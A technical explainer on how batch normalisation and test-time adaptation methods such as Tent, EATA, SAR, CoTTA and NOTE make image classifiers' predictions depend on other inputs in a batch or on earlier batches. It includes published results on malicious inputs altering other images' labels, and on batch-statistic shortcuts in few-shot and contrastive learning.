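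So the normalised values stay bounded even when the mean grows without bound. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) explains this geometrically. If the $n$ activations are the coordinates of a single point, BN subtracts the mean and then moves the point onto a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$, so the squares of the normalised values always add up to $n$. In the batch of four, a huge fourth activation accounts for 3 of the total of 4, and the other three inputs share the remaining 1 equally, which puts each of them at $-\sqrt{1/3} = -0.577$.

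The limit does not depend on the benign activation $x$, so every benign input ends up with the same value and the channel no longer carries any information about them. The learned scale and shift cannot restore that information, since they map equal values to equal values. After the ReLU, the benign inputs still share a single value, which is either zero or positive.

In principle, a small share of the activations is enough for this, but they must be very large. To shrink the spread of the benign values to a tenth, a fifth of the batch would have to lie about 25 benign standard deviations from the benign mean. A single input in a batch of 200 would have to lie about 141 away. Real inputs may not reach these distances, because pixel values have a fixed range and earlier BN layers limit the normalised values that reach later ones. This loss of spread also affects only one of the network's many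 channels at a time.

Even with blending, where the test-batch statistics have weight $w$, the benign values still collapse in the limit to a single number, $-\sqrt{w\,m/(n-m)}$. This is −0.35 for $w = 0.5$ and a 20% share. One proposed defence uses a median, which would stay among the benign activations as long as they are the majority.

### From one layer to the next

The effect grows when the activations pass through a ReLU and a second BN layer. With the original fourth input, the ReLU outputs 0, 0, 0.447 and 1.342. With the 11 in its place, it outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1.709. If a second BN layer receives these values directly, the four inputs become

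- −0.816, −0.816, 0 and 1.633 with the 3, and
- −0.577, −0.577, −0.577 and 1.732 with the 11.

The second line is exactly the limit for an infinitely large activation. After the first BN layer, the 11 had only moved the other three inputs closer together. The ReLU then set all three to zero, so later layers receive the same value for all three in this channel.

When a benign input gets a new companion in its batch, each later BN layer receives activations that earlier layers have already changed, and normalises them with a mean and standard deviation that have also changed. This undoes part of the change, since normalisation cancels a uniform shift or rescaling of a channel, as in the fog example. But in a real network, each filter between BN layers adds up several channels, and the new companion can change the scale of each channel by a different factor. The filter's output then contains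 the channels in new proportions, which subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation cannot correct.

For this reason, one input can affect the others even in a network without ReLUs. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this using a linear network with random weights and BN. They gave it two batches of 64 points that differed in only one point. The two batches were almost perfectly correlated at the input, but the correlation fell rapidly with depth, so inputs that were the same in both batches ended up with very different activations.

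Sensitivity to small changes also grows with depth. In a very wide ReLU network with random weights and large batches, the squared size of the gradient is calculated to increase by a factor of about 1.467 per layer, so the gradient itself would become about 46 times larger over 20 layers.

These figures do not apply to trained image classifiers. The theory covers fully connected networks before training, without the skip connections that carry activations past some of the layers in a ResNet. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion for networks with skip connections. Test-time BN could hardly raise accuracy as much as it does if ordinary inputs in the same batch scrambled a trained network's activations.

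A milder version of the effect appears in trained networks. Wu and Johnson took a ResNet-50 that had normalised its training images in pairs and recomputed its stored statistics from 10,000 images, varying only how many images went through the network together. The validation error was 34.4% with pairs, 32.3% with groups of ten, and 32.0% with groups of 100 or more. They pooled the results with a formula that gives the first BN layer the same mean and variance however the images are grouped, so the difference must come from the deeper layers, where an image's activations depend on which images accompanied it. Wu and Johnson attribute the difference to small differences that accumulate from layer to layer.

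Wu and colleagues examined the statistics in all 53 BN layers of a ResNet-50 when the batch contained malicious inputs optimised to change other inputs' predictions. The statistics barely changed in most layers but changed sharply in the last few. This is consistent with the changes accumulating with depth. However, the optimisation could place the change wherever it affected the label most, and other kinds of input in the batch might alter different layers.

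Wu and colleagues also suspected that networks with more BN layers would be easier to influence, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10-C, they compared a VGG-19 with 16 BN layers and a Wide ResNet with 25. With 10 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, the targeted input received the attacker's chosen label in about 42% of trials on the VGG-19 and 16% on the Wide ResNet. With 40 malicious inputs, the rates were 79% on the VGG-19 and 94% on the Wide ResNet. They concluded that extra BN layers add vulnerability only when there are enough malicious inputs. The two networks also differ in other ways, so the number of BN layers may not be the cause.

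### When the label changes

A classifier scores every class and returns the one with the highest score. Changed activations alter the scores, but the label changes only if a different class then scores highest. The gap between the top two scores, called the margin, therefore determines how much other inputs can shift an input's scores before its label changes.

Suppose the score for "dog" is the third input's activation after the first ReLU, and the score for "cat" is always 0.2. In the batch with the 3, the third input scores 0.447 for "dog" and gets that label. In the batch with the 11, it scores 0 for "dog" and is labelled "cat". If the score for "cat" were −0.5, the third input would be labelled "dog" in both batches.

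In *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure*, Hajaj and Gillies (2018) observed this difference in a CIFAR-10 network. They trained it on balanced batches, each containing exactly one image per class, and used test-batch statistics at test time. They built a balanced batch of ten images that the network classified with high confidence. Then they took an image that it had misclassified under standard conditions and substituted it for each of the ten in turn.

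The network always assigned this image to the class that was missing from the batch, so the image received ten different labels in ten batches. An image that the network recognised with high confidence kept its correct label in all ten. When Hajaj and Gillies inserted two uncertain images at once, the network labelled each as one of the two missing classes.

The shared statistics can evidently carry a lot of information about what else is in a batch. The 44-layer network's error on CIFAR-10 was 3.9% with fixed statistics and 0.69% with balanced test batches and their own statistics. With 100 ImageNet classes and batches of 100, the error fell less, from 10.14% to 6.74%. Nobody could use this method in practice, because balancing a test batch requires the correct labels. A network trained on random batches also can't have learned that every class appears once, so its predictions should depend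 less on the batch. The finding that uncertain predictions change more easily than confident ones is likely to hold more generally.

Wu and colleagues' experiments with malicious inputs are consistent with this. Their attacks on ImageNet-C tended to succeed more often at higher corruption severities, where they expected the network to be less confident. Images with altered brightness, the corruption on which classifiers are most accurate, were the hardest to attack. With five malicious inputs in a batch of 200, the targeted image received the chosen label in 48% of trials under altered brightness and in 100% under defocus blur, though each figure comes from only 25 trials.

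Average accuracy can stay stable while individual predictions change with the other images in the batch. Nado and colleagues raised this dependence as a potential concern about test-time BN, and responded that the method performs well with batches of only 100 and gains little from larger ones. That response concerns accuracy averaged over many images, but two batches can produce the same number of errors even if an individual image is classified correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. Their experiment with stored first-batch statistics addresses the concern more directly.

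### Influence through weight updates

So far, the network's weights have stayed fixed, and inputs have affected each other only through the statistics, in a single pass of the batch through the network. Many test-time adaptation methods also update some of the network's parameters, which links inputs in another way. In Nguyen and Nguyen's description, the system first uses the whole batch to update the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then classifies the batch with $\theta'$. An input that affects the update can therefore affect the prediction for every other input.

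To see how, let $\ell_k(\theta)$ be the quantity that the method tries to reduce for input $k$. In Tent this is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\eta$, one update is

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_k(\theta) .$$

If $f_j$ is one of the class scores for input $j$, a small update changes it by approximately

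$$f_j(\theta') - f_j(\theta) \;\approx\; -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta f_j\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell_k ,$$

and input $i$ contributes the term with $k=i$. Its influence is strong if the two gradients point in similar or opposite directions, so that making the network more confident about input $i$ also changes the score for input $j$. If the gradients are at right angles, it has no effect to this order.

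This formula also contains the factor $1/n$, but there are important differences from influence through the statistics:

| | Through the statistics | Through weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Means and standard deviations | Learned parameters, such as BN's scale and shift |
| What sets the strength | Batch size and the activations | Batch size, learning rate, number of steps and the gradients |
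| Does it require BN? | It requires a layer that shares statistics between inputs | No |
| When does it end? | With the batch, unless the system stores the statistics | When the system resets the parameters |

In test-time BN, one input can change another's prediction only through the batch statistics, while in a method that keeps the training statistics and updates the weights, it can do so only through the weight updates. Both effects occur in Tent, and they interact because Tent updates its weights to minimise the entropy of the predictions, which depends on the batch statistics.

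Wu and colleagues tested whether malicious inputs need to exploit the weight update. In most of their experiments, they optimised these inputs as if the parameters would stay fixed, considering only the inputs' effect on the normalisation statistics. Against Tent on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, these inputs produced the attacker's chosen label in 83.87% of trials. Accounting for the update gave 82.80% and took about ten times as much computing time. Across datasets and methods, the difference was usually below one percentage point.

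The updates in these experiments were small, with one step per batch and a learning rate of 0.001. When Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.005, the success rate of the attack on Tent with five malicious inputs on ImageNet-C fell from 75.73% to 52.00%. They had designed the inputs for the parameters before the update, and the larger update moved the network further from those. So a large update affects predictions, but this comparison does not show how much an attacker could gain by designing inputs for it. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* reports that updating a network on crafted inputs can worsen its predictions for benign ones, but cautions that attacks built on overly strong assumptions may overstate the risk.

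## Which test-time adaptation methods link inputs, and for how long?

Plain test-time BN links inputs only within a batch, because it computes new means and variances for each batch. Many other test-time adaptation (TTA) methods store values computed from test inputs, such as a running average of the statistics or updated weights, so their predictions can depend on inputs classified much earlier.

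Shao and colleagues sort methods by how long changes to the model last. Online methods accumulate changes from one batch to the next. Batch methods reset the model after every batch. A third group adapts to the entire test set before making any predictions with the adapted model, so every input can affect every other input's prediction. An algorithm can belong to more than one group, depending on when the system resets it. Tent can run in all three ways.

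### Moving averages of test statistics

The simplest way to carry information forward is to average the statistics over successive test batches. If $\hat\mu_t$ is a channel's mean in batch $t$, the layer updates its stored mean by

$$\mu_t = (1-m)\,\mu_{t-1} + m\,\hat\mu_t ,$$

and its variance by the same rule. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, use an update of this form and describe an earlier method, Online Domain Adaptation (ONDA), that also averages over test batches.

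Starting from the training mean $\mu_0$, the stored mean after $T$ batches is

$$\mu_T = (1-m)^T\mu_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{T} m\,(1-m)^{T-j}\,\hat\mu_j .$$

A batch therefore has weight $m(1-m)^k$ after $k$ further batches, and each of its $N$ images has $1/N$ of that weight. With $m=0.1$, the weight is 10% at first, about 5% after seven further batches, 1% after 22 and 0.1% after 44. With $m=0.01$, the weight takes 69 batches to halve.

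In plain test-time BN, a batch has weight 1 in its own statistics and weight 0 in all later ones. With the moving average and $m=0.1$, its successive weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which also sum to 1. The average therefore weakens the link within a batch but extends it to later batches. This may still change fewer labels, since a small change in the statistics changes only the labels of predictions with a narrow margin.

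### Tent, step by step

Tent adds weight updates to test-time BN. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, take a trained network, discard its training statistics and repeat four steps for every batch of test inputs:

1. Pass the batch through the network, normalising each channel with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. Return the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and average it over the batch.
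4. Change the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of every BN layer by one small gradient step that lowers this average: $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, and likewise for $\beta$.

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 each and 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because it needs no labels and because confident predictions were more often correct on corrupted images. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

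By default, Tent returns its predictions before it updates the parameters, so the update takes effect only from the next batch. Inputs within a batch therefore influence one another only through the normalisation statistics. If the system instead updates first and then classifies the same batch again, as Nguyen and Nguyen describe, the inputs also influence one another through the updated parameters. This needs an extra pass through the network.

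A weight update does not fade as a moving average does. With plain gradient descent, the parameters after $T$ batches are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient from batch $t$, and the first term of the sum counts as much as the last. Later steps may happen to cancel an earlier one, but the rule contains nothing that removes it. One corruption in ImageNet-C at one severity has 50,000 images, or 782 batches of 64, so the first batch can influence the other 781.

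Tent also needs batches because it could make a single prediction certain by giving all the probability to the class already in the lead. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using one set of parameters for the whole batch. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that, with one image at a time, Tent's accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise fell to 0.1%, below the unadapted network's 2.2%. They suggest a sliding window, in which the network processes each new image together with a fixed number of earlier ones. With a window length of 64, Tent reached 29.5%. Each image then contributes to the statistics for the next 64 predictions, and its effect on the weights remains after it leaves the window.

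The updated parameters also improve predictions on inputs not used in the updates. Wang and colleagues adapted a network to one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested it on another. When the two sets were the same size, its error was less than 0.1 percentage points away from the error of a network adapted to the test images themselves. So Tent's parameters, like BN statistics, could be learned from a separate sample of the same conditions and then kept fixed.

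### What happens without a reset

Test protocols often reset the network whenever the corruption changes, but a deployed system would have to detect that change itself. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in sequence at the highest severity. Tent misclassified 18.6% of images when it was reset at each new corruption and 20.7% when it was never reset. Plain test-time BN, which had nothing to reset, misclassified 20.4%.

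The difference was much larger on CIFAR-100-C. Tent's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption, Gaussian noise, to 90.4% on the last, JPEG compression. Test-time BN's error was 42.1% on the first and 41.2% on the last. Both methods were tested on the same sequence of corruptions, some harder than others, but only Tent carried its updates from one corruption to the next.

### EATA and SAR: fewer inputs change the weights

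Two successors of Tent restrict which inputs contribute to the update. EATA (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applies two filters to each batch.

The first filter removes uncertain inputs, keeping only those whose entropy $E$ is below $E_0=0.4\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $E_0$ is 2.76. EATA then multiplies each remaining input's contribution by $e^{E_0-E}$, so an ImageNet image classified with near certainty can count almost 16 times as much as one just under the threshold.

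The second filter removes inputs that would add little new information. EATA keeps a moving average of the network's past outputs and skips an input whose output is too similar to this average. Earlier inputs therefore also help determine which later inputs may change the weights. On average, about half of the ImageNet-C images at the highest severity passed both filters.

Neither filter removes an input from the batch statistics. EATA can only compute the entropy after the batch has gone through the network, and by then every input has contributed to the means and variances. An uncertain image that the filter excludes from the weight update can therefore still change the predictions for other images in the batch.

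EATA also limits how far the parameters drift. Its training objective includes the penalty

$$\beta\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{o})^2 ,$$

where $\theta_i^{o}$ is a parameter's original value, $\omega_i$ estimates its importance for ordinary images, and $\beta$ here is the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient descent, the penalty removes the fraction $2\eta\beta\omega_i$ of the drift at each step. An important parameter is pulled back quickly, but one with an importance near zero can retain old changes for a long time.

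*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAR, which also filters inputs by entropy but is designed for networks with group or layer normalisation. These layers compute statistics from each input alone, and SAR, like Tent, predicts before it updates, so inputs in the same batch do not affect one another's predictions. An input can still affect predictions for later batches, because SAR changes the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, except in the last part of the network.

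For each update, SAR looks for nearby parameter values at which the entropy is especially high and uses the gradient from there. This steers the network towards values where small changes have little effect on the entropy, so an unusual input should do less damage. In a test with 50,000 noisy images, only 12,710 contributed to the updates.

SAR restores its original parameters when it detects signs of collapse, a state in which the network assigns nearly every input to one class with great confidence. It keeps a moving average of the entropy and resets if this falls below 0.2. If the average never falls that low, SAR never resets, so an input's influence has no fixed end. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RDump as resetting the parameters periodically instead, which limits how long any input's influence can last.

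### CoTTA: a slow teacher and random restoration

Wang, Fink and colleagues proposed CoTTA for conditions that keep changing. It updates every trainable weight and maintains two copies of the network, a student and a teacher.

For each batch, the teacher makes the predictions that the system returns. If the original network has low confidence in an input, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of it (32 in the CIFAR experiments) to get a more reliable training target. The student then takes a gradient step towards the targets, and the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

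$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1} ,$$

where $\theta'$ are the teacher's weights, $\theta$ the student's, and $\alpha$ is close to 1. Finally, CoTTA resets each student weight to its original value with probability 0.01.

This restoration makes old changes fade. The chance that a given weight has not been restored for $k$ steps is $0.99^k$, or 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300. An input still has some influence after 300 steps, though, because the teacher's weights include a share of earlier students' weights, and every new update depends on weights that earlier inputs helped to set.

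CoTTA's error over the CIFAR-10-C sequence was 16.2% with random restoration and 17.4% without it. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that over 100 repeats of the sequence, CoTTA's accuracy eventually deteriorated, even with $\alpha=0.9999$. *CTTA-T* (2025) adapts restoration to text classifiers and restores the teacher's weights instead of the student's, to keep the teacher from fitting one temporary set of conditions too closely.

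CoTTA normalises with test-batch statistics when the network has BN layers, so inputs in the same batch still affect each other's predictions. Its slowly updated teacher and weight restoration moderate only the influence that passes through the weights.

### NOTE: predict alone, learn from a memory

Gong and colleagues designed NOTE for streams in which similar inputs arrive together, such as the long runs of cars that a vehicle encounters on a motorway. NOTE classifies each input without using the rest of the batch and adapts using a small memory of past inputs.

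NOTE's normalisation layer starts from the stored mean and variance and corrects them only if the input's statistics differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a grid of 64 positions. If the activations were independent, the mean over one image would typically vary by $1/\sqrt{64}=0.125$. The layer ignores differences of up to four times this amount, or 0.5, and adds only the excess to the stored mean. It therefore normalises an image whose channel mean is 0.3 with the stored mean of 0, and an image whose channel mean is 0.8 with a mean of 0.3. It corrects the variance in a similar way.

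The memory holds 64 inputs, balanced across the predicted classes. After every 64 new inputs, NOTE uses the memory to update the stored statistics by a moving average and take one entropy step on the scales and shifts. An input that stays in the memory for several updates can therefore have more total weight in the statistics than an input used in only one.

NOTE thus stops inputs in the same batch from influencing each other, but an input can still influence later ones. On CIFAR-10-C in random order, its error was 17.6%, against 17.8% for CoTTA, the best of the other methods that Gong and colleagues tested. A network can therefore match the accuracy of a batch-based method without using a batch to make its predictions. However, Gong and colleagues put the new layers into the network before training it, whereas Tent and CoTTA work with existing models.

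SoTTA screens out low-confidence inputs and smooths its BN statistics with a moving average, according to *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). RoTTA addresses streams of related inputs, as NOTE does, and updates only some of the network's weights, according to *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*.

### Adapting to one input at a time

A method that adapts to each input alone and then discards the changes creates no link between inputs. MEMO does this by passing altered copies of the input through the network, averaging the predicted probabilities and minimising the entropy of that average (*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, 2023). The average can only be confident if the copies receive similar predictions, so the network has to become less sensitive to the alterations. MEMO updates the whole network, classifies the input and then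 restores the original weights.

The repeated passes are slow. Niu, Wu and colleagues compared run times on 50,000 images in their SAR paper. MEMO, using 64 altered copies per image, took 55,980 seconds, or 1.1 seconds per image. Tent took 110 seconds and SAR took 115. DDA, which leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a separate generative model to make each image look more like the training data, took 146,220 seconds.

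Discarding the changes also reduces accuracy. The EATA experiments tested versions of several methods on the same ResNet-50. The table gives their error rates on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Which other inputs can affect a prediction? | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 82.0 |
| MEMO | None | 76.1 |
| Tent, reset after every batch | Same batch | 69.4 |
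| New BN statistics only | Same batch | 66.5 |
| Tent, reset between corruptions | Same batch and earlier ones | 57.4 |
| EATA, reset between corruptions | Same batch and earlier ones | 52.2 |

Tent did slightly worse than using new normalisation statistics alone when it was reset after every batch. Its advantage in this experiment came entirely from accumulating updates across batches, which also makes its predictions depend on earlier batches.

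The same pattern appears without BN. Test-time training (TTT) updates a network by training it to predict how far an image has been rotated. This task needs no human labels, but the network must be prepared for it during training. On CIFAR-10-C, with a network that used group normalisation, TTT reduced the error from 22.8% to 15.6% when it kept its updates, but only to 21.5% when it reset after each image. TTT can adapt to a single image at a time, but if it keeps its updates, each image can affect the predictions for all later ones.

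Single-input methods sometimes outperform methods that link inputs. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic images, MEMO had an error of 58.8%, compared with 59.7% for new BN statistics alone and 57.7% for Tent. Schneider and colleagues' method, which blends the training statistics with those of a single image, takes far less computation because it requires no weight updates, but its gain was also modest.

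### Quantiles and feature banks

Newer methods can link inputs in ways that checking only the BN layers would not reveal. Mehrbod and colleagues' adaptive quantile recalibration (AQR), which maps each channel's activations onto their training range by rank, also works after group and layer normalisation. In networks that use these, AQR links inputs within a batch that the original network processed independently. On ImageNet-C at severity 3, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation from 55.7% to 58.1%, and that of a fine-tuned vision transformer with layer normalisation from 60.0% to 63.8%.

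In AQR, one image in a batch of 128 supplies 1/128 of a channel's activations, so within a single layer it can shift the rank of any other activation by less than one percentile, however extreme its values are. Its effect on a batch mean has no such limit. AQR changes no weights and always maps to the same stored training values, so one batch does not affect the next.

SAR², the 2025 extension of SAR, also stores an average internal representation for each class and updates these averages as inputs arrive. When a class is missing from the current batch, SAR² uses its stored average to calculate the weight update. Earlier inputs can therefore affect later predictions through the stored averages as well as the weights. They can also do so through EATA's average output and through momentum, the running average of past gradients that many of these methods use to smooth their updates. Resetting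 the weights but not these stored values does not fully remove the influence of earlier inputs.

### The methods side by side

The table applies when each method predicts before it updates, except MEMO, which updates first. "Own" means the statistics come from the input being classified.

| Method | Source of statistics | Weights changed | Influence within the batch | Influence on later batches |
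|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time BN | Current batch | None | Yes | None |
| ONDA | Moving average over test batches | None | Yes, if the average includes the current batch | Fades geometrically |
| AQR | Current batch's percentiles, mapped to training percentiles | None | Yes | None |
| Tent | Current batch | BN scale and shift | Through statistics | Through weights, until a reset |
| EATA | Current batch | BN scale and shift, from selected inputs | Through statistics | Through weights, which a penalty pulls back, and the average output |
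| CoTTA | Current batch, in BN networks | All | Through statistics | Through weights, partly restored at each step |
| SAR | Own, with group or layer normalisation | Most normalisation scales and shifts, from selected inputs | None | Through weights, until low entropy triggers a reset |
| NOTE | Stored statistics, corrected by own | Normalisation scale and shift | None | Through weights and a moving average of statistics |
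| MEMO with reset | No other test input | All, temporarily | None | None |

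## Where else do networks draw on the other inputs in a batch?

Test inputs can share statistics even when conditions have not changed since training. This happens in much of few-shot learning, for example. BN also links inputs during training, when the other examples in a batch may hold clues to the correct answer. A network can learn to rely on those clues and then fail when they are missing.

### Few-shot learning

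*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, a meta-learning method for few-shot tasks, which have only a handful of labelled examples. Like MAML, Reptile looks for starting weights from which a network can learn such tasks quickly. It repeatedly picks a task, trains the network on it for a few steps, and moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained weights.

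Reptile was tested in two ways. In one, the network classified each test image separately, using BN statistics computed from the labelled examples and that single test image. In the other, it classified all of a task's test images together, one from each class, and they shared statistics. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Mini-ImageNet (photographs) and Omniglot (handwritten characters).

| Task | Classified separately | Sharing statistics |
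|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 labelled image per class | 47.07 | 49.97 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 5 labelled images per class | 62.74 | 65.99 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 labelled image per class | 88.14 | 89.43 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 labelled images per class | 96.65 | 97.12 |

Sharing statistics moved Reptile from behind MAML to ahead of it on the two Mini-ImageNet tasks. MAML's published scores, which also relied on shared statistics, were 48.70% and 63.11%.

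Bronskill and colleagues showed how much such scores depend on the make-up of the test batch. They trained MAML with shared test statistics and then varied only the grouping of the test images. On Mini-ImageNet with five classes and five labelled images per class, where guessing would give 20%, accuracy was 59.7% when the model processed all the test images together, 30.3% when it processed them one at a time, and 27.2% when it processed them one class at a time. A single image gives a poor estimate of the statistics, but accuracy was just as low with several images of one class, so it also depended on having the right mix of classes.

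Bronskill and colleagues therefore argue that papers must label such methods as transductive. The scores hold only if test images arrive together and in a suitable mix, and sharing information between images can also violate privacy constraints. Using training statistics instead did not solve the problem, because averages over all the training tasks do not suit a new one. With them, MAML scored 20.2% on the same task.

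Their alternative, TaskNorm, takes its statistics from the new task's labelled examples and from the one image that it is classifying. If $\mu_D,\sigma_D^2$ are a channel's statistics over the labelled examples and $\mu_x,\sigma_x^2$ are those of the image itself, the layer uses

$$\mu = \alpha\mu_D + (1-\alpha)\mu_x ,$$

$$\sigma^2 = \alpha\left[\sigma_D^2 + (\mu_D-\mu)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\left[\sigma_x^2 + (\mu_x-\mu)^2\right].$$

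The squared terms add the distance between the two means to the variance, which Schneider and colleagues' simpler blend leaves out. The network learns during training how the weight $\alpha$ depends on the number of labelled examples. With more than about 25 examples, $\alpha$ was close to 1 in the trained networks, so the image's own statistics contributed little.

TaskNorm was less accurate than shared test statistics on small tasks. Using MAML on Mini-ImageNet, it scored 58.7% with five labelled images per class and 42.4% with one, compared with 59.7% and 45.5% for the shared statistics. TaskNorm did better on Meta-Dataset, a harder benchmark whose tasks have between 5 and 500 labelled examples. In a comparison of eleven normalisation schemes on that benchmark, its average rank was 2.38, compared with 3.92 for shared test statistics. Bronskill and colleagues suggest that the larger number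 of labelled examples helped TaskNorm, while uneven numbers of images per class may have hurt the shared statistics.

### Learning the pattern of a batch

A network can also learn to depend on the other inputs in its training batches when nobody intends it to. Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, trained an ImageNet classifier on batches of 32 images, with two images from each of 16 randomly chosen classes. Engineers sometimes build batches this way, for example to train a network to give similar images similar representations.

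In a random batch of 32 images drawn from 1,000 equally common classes, the chance that at least one other image shares a given image's class is about 3%. In Ioffe's batches, another image always did, so any trace of the other images' classes in the batch statistics helped narrow down the given image's class.

Using training statistics, the classifier reached only 67% accuracy on test images, compared with 78.3% for one trained on random batches. It scored only 72.8% even on its training images. When Ioffe gave it test batches made up of pairs and normalised using each batch's statistics, its accuracy rose to 76.5%.

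That comparison changed both how the images were grouped and where the statistics came from. Wu and Johnson separated the two changes when they repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50. Using each test batch's own statistics, their network predicted well on paired batches but badly on random ones. It also did badly with freshly computed training statistics. Inaccurate stored averages therefore cannot explain the failure, and the network must have learned to use the pairs.

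Ioffe tried two remedies. One was to split each training batch into two halves, with one image of every pair in each, and normalise the halves separately. This raised accuracy to 77.4%. The other was a new layer, Batch Renormalization, which corrects the normalised activations towards the values that stored statistics would give:

$$\hat x = \frac{x-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}\,r + d, \qquad r=\frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma}, \qquad d=\frac{\mu_B-\mu}{\sigma} .$$

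Here $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ come from the current batch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are moving averages. Substituting $r$ and $d$ gives $\hat x = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, so the output doesn't depend on the other inputs in the current batch. The gradient calculation treats $r$ and $d$ as constants but still includes the batch's mean and standard deviation, as in ordinary BN, to keep training stable. In practice the layer limits the size of $r$ and $d$, so the other inputs can still affect the output when a batch is very unusual. With this layer, the network trained on pairs reached 78.5%, the same as with random batches.

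### Regions of one image

Wu and Johnson found the same problem in a realistic system, the object detector Mask R-CNN. The detector first proposes regions of an image that may contain objects. A second part of the network, the head, then classifies each region and refines its outline. When the head contains BN layers, they normalise over a batch of regions, typically hundreds from each image.

In training, each graphics processor usually normalises its own regions. If it holds only one image, all its regions come from the same scene, and many overlap or show related objects. The head can then use the shared statistics to get information about the other regions. The table gives the resulting box AP (average precision), a score out of 100 for finding objects and drawing boxes around them. All the tests processed one image at a time.

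| Training of the head | Statistics in testing | Box AP |
|---|---|---|
| One image per processor | Training statistics | 30.7 |
| One image per processor | The test image's regions | 41.5 |
| Two images per processor | Training statistics | 40.1 |
| Two images per processor | The test image's regions | 41.3 |
| One image per processor, regions shuffled | Training statistics | 41.7 |
| Statistics synchronised across processors | Training statistics | 41.7 |
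| No normalisation in the head | None | 41.1 |

When training used one image per processor, replacing the training statistics with those of the test image added 10.8 points. Training with two images per processor removed most of the problem, which fits the explanation, since regions from unrelated scenes dilute the clues. Shuffling dilutes them further by distributing the regions at random among the processors before they enter the head and restoring their order afterwards. Synchronisation computes one mean and variance from the regions on all the processors. With either method, the head worked well with training statistics, so the detector did not need shared statistics in testing.

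Wu and Johnson still consider it legitimate for the regions to share statistics here. All the regions come from one image, so the predictions for that image don't depend on which other images the system is processing. The regions affect one another, but batch isolation, in the sense used here, concerns separate inputs. They say that using the test batch's statistics is often not legitimate in ordinary image classification.

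Sharing statistics between test images would help some ordinary classifiers. Wu and Johnson trained a ResNet-50 that normalised images in pairs. With no distribution shift, its error was about 6.5 percentage points lower when it used the statistics of each test pair than when it used accurate training statistics. They got similar results without linking test images when they froze the statistics for the last 20 of 100 passes through the training data. This gave the network time to adjust to fixed statistics, and its error was 25.2%.

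### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. In a common version, software makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns one copy into a list of numbers $q$, the query, and the other into a matching key $k_+$. It must then pick out $k_+$ from among many keys $k_i$, the rest of which come from other images. The loss to be minimised is

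$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the query resembles its own key and differs from the others. The matching task has no value in itself. Its purpose is to make the network learn features that are useful for other tasks, such as recognising objects.

Batch normalisation can make it trivial for a network to match a query to its key. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, divided each batch of 256 images among eight processors, which computed their statistics separately. A query and its matching key were normalised alongside copies of the same 32 images, whereas the other keys came from earlier batches. The group's statistics could therefore act as a "signature" that revealed the matching key. Accuracy on the matching task soon exceeded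 99.9%, but the network became less useful for classifying ImageNet images.

To fix this, they shuffled the images before distributing them to the network that computes the keys, and restored the order afterwards, so that the query and its key got their statistics from different groups. A variant that took its matching keys from earlier batches did not have the problem.

*SimCLR*, the method in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), uses synchronised statistics instead. Its keys all come from the current batch, so they can all be normalised with the same mean and variance. Both remedies prevent the network from using the statistics to identify the right key, but the inputs in a batch still affect one another's outputs.

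An earlier method trained the network to match patches of a single image and limited how much of the image it could use for each patch. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports that BN harmed the results of large models, probably because the shared statistics let information bypass this limit. Layer normalisation avoided the problem and recovered much of BN's training efficiency.

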